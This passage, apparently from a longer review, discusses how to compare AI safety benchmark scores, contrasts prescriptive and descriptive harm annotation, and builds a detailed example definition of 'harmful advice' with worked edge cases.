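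The studies above fit this table unevenly. InjecAgent shows saturation, and the reversal between Grok and GPT-5.4 reflects different risks. The two wording tests in aiXamine measure a different construct from the refusal tests, but they also use different classifiers, so the low tau cannot be attributed to definitions alone. The ambiguity study comes closest to isolating a scoring rule, because the researchers changed only the value of the 0.5 verdicts. None of these studies ranked models by judging the same responses under two competing definitions of harm, so they show that rankings often disagree but not how much of the disagreement comes from definitions.

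Wang and colleagues add that benchmarks with different aims can both be valid even when their scores disagree. The disagreement becomes a problem when somebody uses one benchmark's score in place of the other's.

### When to average scores

A tester may average scores that measure the same construct, count the same unit (such as responses to harmful requests) and come from the same version of the same judge. The seven refusal tests in aiXamine nearly meet these conditions, but they don't all use the same judge. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the results, publish those weights, and try at least one other reasonable set. If the models' ranking changes with the weights, as it does for models A and B, the tester should not use the average to decide which model is safer.

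Scores should appear side by side when each has a clear meaning but they measure different things. Refusal of harmful requests and wrongful refusal of harmless ones belong in separate columns, as do misuse and hidden instructions for agents. Each column should show the number of items and a margin of error. If many verdicts are ambiguous, they should have their own column.

Two scores should not be compared if nobody can find out what one of them measures, or if one counts harmful prompts and the other counts harmful responses. The same applies to toxicity rates from different versions of a classifier, and to unsafe rates from judges with different policies. If the testers saved the responses, someone can rejudge them all under one definition and compare the new scores. Otherwise, the original scores should be reported in separate tables.

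## Writing a harm definition that others can apply

Much of this rejudging and relabelling would be unnecessary if dataset authors published enough detail for other people to apply their labels. Before authors write a definition, they have to decide whether annotators should follow a rule or give their own opinions.

### Rule or opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's creators write down one view of what counts as harmful, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and the dataset records how they differ.

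A low kappa means different things under prescriptive and descriptive approaches. Under a prescriptive approach, it shows that annotators misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has gaps, and the authors should fix whichever problem they find. Under a descriptive approach, it may reflect real disagreement, which the authors set out to measure. But careless annotation also lowers kappa, and the statistic can't distinguish it from real disagreement.

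To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 crowdworkers label 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not, and gave each group different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

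The one-sentence definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or people for belonging to one. Many safety datasets define a category in no more detail, yet the annotators who read this definition agreed with each other no better than those who gave their own opinions. The researchers chose only tweets on which Davidson's annotators had split two to one. These were hard cases, so agreement on ordinary tweets would probably be higher in all three groups.

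A benchmark score requires prescriptive labels, meaning that all annotators apply the same rule. The failure rate should measure how often a model breaks that rule. If annotators apply different rules, the rate depends partly on who did the labelling.

A study of disagreement needs many descriptive labels. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people, or about 100 ratings per prompt. They chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about and recorded the raters' demographic and psychological traits, so the dataset is good for studying who disagrees about what. An overall "unsafe rate" from it would mean little, because the prompts were chosen to be contentious and a majority vote would discard the disagreement that the researchers set out to collect.

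Datasets that follow neither approach are the hardest to use. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 abusive language datasets and found two that fitted neither. One was Davidson's, whose annotators received a brief definition but still had to judge the writer's intent themselves. Authors who want both kinds of label can ask annotators two questions, such as "Does this break the rule?" and "Do you personally find this harmful?", and keep the answers in separate columns.

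### Where the published recommendations differ

Four works list what to decide or publish, each for a different purpose. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* describes six characteristics for designers of harm benchmarks to consider. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for language model benchmarks on any subject. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements that a replacement for Perspective should meet, and Solanke proposes a standard register of metrics.

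The first three recommend a clear statement of the construct and its limits. Bean and colleagues add that authors should measure the construct's parts separately and that, when there is no agreed definition, it helps to state what the construct is not. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* also includes the question of where the authors got their idea of the harm, for example from research, industry or their own experience.

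Only *Characteristics of Harmful Text* treats who is harmed as a separate decision. The harm may fall on society in general or on the text's subject, reader or apparent author, as when an email program completes a sentence with something the sender would never write. Of the 17 benchmarks the researchers examined, 14 covered harm to the subject and only four covered harm to the reader. Bad advice mainly harms readers, so most of those benchmarks would have missed it.

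The paper's case study of Perspective shows what can go wrong when this decision stays implicit. Jigsaw designed the classifier to flag comments that might make readers leave a discussion, but many benchmarks use it to check whether a model's text harms the people it describes. Norms for human comments may not suit models either. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur among themselves, but it is unclear whether readers would accept the word from a model, which can't belong to the group. Jigsaw also trained the classifier on comments, which are closer to news and Wikipedia text than to books. DeepMind's collection of books scored as more toxic on average than its news or Wikipedia text, perhaps because novels contain ruder dialogue or because the classifier handles unfamiliar prose badly.

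Authors also need to state the unit they labelled and how much context annotators saw. "They should all be killed" looks like a threat until the reader sees that the previous sentence was about buggy experiments. Labels on individual responses also can't detect harms that only appear across many responses. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* points out that "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male may do harm overall.

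Separate labels for intent and content, as in Berlin and Swanda's constitutions, also help when a harmless request produces harmful text. For example, a summary of a forum thread may repeat harassing material even though the user meant no harm. A company needs the intent label to investigate abusive users and the content label to protect readers.

Severity has the least support, since none of the four lists includes it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* leaves it out of its six characteristics because it is more useful for choosing which harms to study than for designing a benchmark, and because grading it depends on the designers' values. A reusable label still needs to specify at least a minimum level of harm, or annotators will disagree about whether to flag advice that causes minor harm, such as a bad haircut.

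The sources also differ on how to treat disagreement among annotators. Hartmann and colleagues want a score to reflect how much people agree, and Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that preserve the variation in subjective labels. Berlin and Swanda instead treat disagreement mainly as a sign that the definition needs another rule. Each position suits one of the two approaches to annotation. Authors can serve both kinds of user by publishing every annotator's label alongside the final one.

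Publishing details about annotators is harder because it puts more personal data in circulation, as Hartmann et al. concede. Both Hartmann et al. and Bean et al. still want annotators' demographics reported, because people's backgrounds affect what they consider toxic. Publishing only totals for all annotators would reveal less than attaching a profile to each label, but nobody could then trace a disputed label to a particular demographic group.

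Solanke's register would record exactly what each metric means, the type of judge, the rule for combining results and any departure from the standard definition. It would not fix an undefined category, because an author could fill in every field for a "harmful response rate" without explaining "harmful". Hartmann and colleagues want a citable version of the model, dataset and metric behind every result. Their example is EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used testing program. Its contributors raise a task's version number whenever a change would break comparisons with earlier results, and they record the date and reason. Authors should publish the judge's prompt and threshold under the same version number.

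Several of Hartmann's requirements, such as independent audits and funding from more than one institution, apply to whoever runs a shared tool, so a dataset's authors can't meet them alone.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the relevant guideline with each item, a step that none of the four lists includes. Annotators usually don't record which part of a guideline they relied on, so nobody can later tell why an item has its label. If the guideline were stored, an auditor could check whether the rule fits the item instead of guessing at the annotator's reasoning.

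### From "harmful advice" to a usable definition

Suppose a dataset has a category called "harmful advice", defined as "responses containing advice that could cause harm". This definition is circular and could cover anything from recommending a fatal dose to recommending a bad restaurant. The invented version below is partly modelled on the structure of Berlin and Swanda's template, which includes required elements, rulings on edge cases and a rule for unclear cases.

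| Entry | Harmful advice, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Construct | Advice that would put the user, or someone in the user's care, at serious risk and that a competent professional would reject |
| Who suffers the harm | The user or someone in the user's care; help with harming anyone else belongs under "crime" |
| Unit | One response, read with the whole conversation |
| Element 1 | The response recommends or approves doing something, or doing nothing |
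| Element 2 | Following it would create or increase a realistic risk of serious harm |
| Element 3 | A professional who knew only what the user had written by then would advise against it |
| Included | Advice on health, law, money and physical safety |
| Excluded | Rude or unpopular advice, fiction, and general information without a recommendation |
| Severity | Grade 1: hospital treatment, or loss of a legal right or a month's income. Grade 2: death, permanent injury or loss of a home |
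| In doubt | Label as not harmful unless all three elements are clear, and send the item for review |
| Annotators | Two people with relevant professional training per item, with their fields and countries |
| Agreement | Kappa for the final label and for each element |
| Judge | Model, version, date, full prompt and threshold |

Some cases will still be hard, so the authors should publish their decisions on these as well.

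A user with epilepsy has had no seizures for a month and asks whether they can stop taking their tablets. The model replies, "Yes, you can stop now, but I'm not a doctor." This advice is harmful because stopping epilepsy medication suddenly can bring on seizures, and the disclaimer doesn't correct the wrong answer. The current MLCommons rules allow a full answer with a disclaimer, so a dataset that follows them might label the same response as acceptable. Readers can see why the labels differ by comparing the two definitions.

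A user asks what to take for a headache, and the model suggests ibuprofen. In the next message, the user mentions a stomach ulcer, which makes ibuprofen risky. The first response is not harmful advice, because element 3 depends on what the user had written by then. If the user had mentioned the ulcer before the model responded, the same response would be harmful advice.

**Safer ways to do something dangerous.** A user says they are going to take ecstasy at a festival and asks how to reduce the risk. The model gives accurate advice about overheating, mixing drugs and finding medical help. Following this advice makes the user safer than the original plan would, so it fails element 2 and is not harmful advice. A dataset with a separate category for illegal drugs could still include it in that category.

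Under this definition, the earlier reply "Yes, that's fine" to a question about taking two medicines that are dangerous together is harmful advice, even though the words are innocent. The letter that cheats pensioners belongs under "crime" because it harms people other than the user.

Annotators should record a separate answer for each element. The ibuprofen response would have "yes" for elements 1 and 2 and "no" for element 3. A hospital that wanted to count every dangerous answer, including those where the model couldn't have predicted the danger, could ignore element 3 and recalculate the rate without relabelling anything.

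People could reasonably object to parts of this definition. A month's income is an arbitrary limit, the definition omits emotional harm, and element 3 requires expertise that most crowdworkers lack. But critics can point to the part they dislike and propose a replacement, which they could not do with "advice that could cause harm".

### The price of a long guideline

Detailed guidelines cost money, although the sources give few figures. Röttger and colleagues paid their annotators at least £16 an hour, so half an hour of reading for each of the 20 people with the detailed guidelines would have added about £160. Writing the guidelines probably costs much more, because it takes someone who knows both the subject and the data, and usually several rounds of testing. Berlin and Swanda write that retraining annotators after every revision is prohibitively expensive, but they don't publish costs.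 Hartmann and colleagues say they haven't priced their proposals.

Long guidelines can also be harder to use. Berlin and Swanda's annotators often relied on intuition instead of the long constitutions. The crowdworkers in the hate speech experiment did well with detailed guidelines, perhaps because they had only one category to apply. The studies used different texts and tasks, so the comparison only weakly supports giving annotators one category at a time. For a small dataset, a paragraph and a few decided cases may be enough.

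### Whose view the rule enforces

A prescriptive guideline makes annotators apply one view, which may be that of a narrow group. Röttger and colleagues accept that such a guideline can sideline minority opinions if marginalised people have no part in writing it. They cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic, and a survey in eight countries that found large differences in how harmful people considered sexually explicit language. People in all eight countries considered support for mass murder very harmful, so the objection to imposing one view is stronger for some categories than for others.

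A short definition doesn't avoid the problem. Annotators given the one-sentence definition of hate speech disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave their opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own views. A vague guideline probably lets the annotators' culture influence the labels without anyone having to justify it. The shortage of benchmarks in other languages makes this influence harder to notice. All 17 benchmarks examined in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* test for harms in English, and 165 of the 195 in Solanke's catalogue cover only English.

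A better response is to name the country and audience a definition is meant for, and to date it, since opinions change. Authors could also first run a small descriptive survey of people from the groups that the category affects. If those groups disagree about a type of item, the authors will still have to choose a rule, but they can publish the disagreement next to it. Eviction law differs between countries, so the legal items in the advice example would need a separate version for each country.

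### Agreement on the wrong thing

The hate speech experiment measured only agreement, so its kappa of 0.78 can't show whether the guidelines define hate speech well.

The group with detailed guidelines does not seem to have agreed more simply because it used one label for nearly everything. If the published percentages count pairs of annotators, the rarer label made up about 17% of that group's answers and about 20% in each of the other groups. That difference is far too small to explain the rise in kappa.

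Berlin and Swanda's first harassment constitution is the best evidence that a precise definition can miss what people consider harmful. It explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures. When models applied it, they missed 26 harassment conversations, 23 of which all four annotators had flagged. Some of those labels may have broken the constitution's rules, but a rule that all four annotators ignore should probably be reconsidered.

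Authors can test for this by asking people who haven't read the definition to judge the responses. For harmful advice, they could show 100 responses to doctors, lawyers and financial advisers and ask which would worry them if a client followed the advice. Suppose these experts pick 30, and the dataset's two annotators both label the same 15 of those 30 as harmful and no others. The annotators' kappa would be a perfect 1, but the definition would miss half of what the experts consider dangerous. Reading the other 15 would show whether the definition has a gap or the experts were worrying about harms that the authors deliberately left out.
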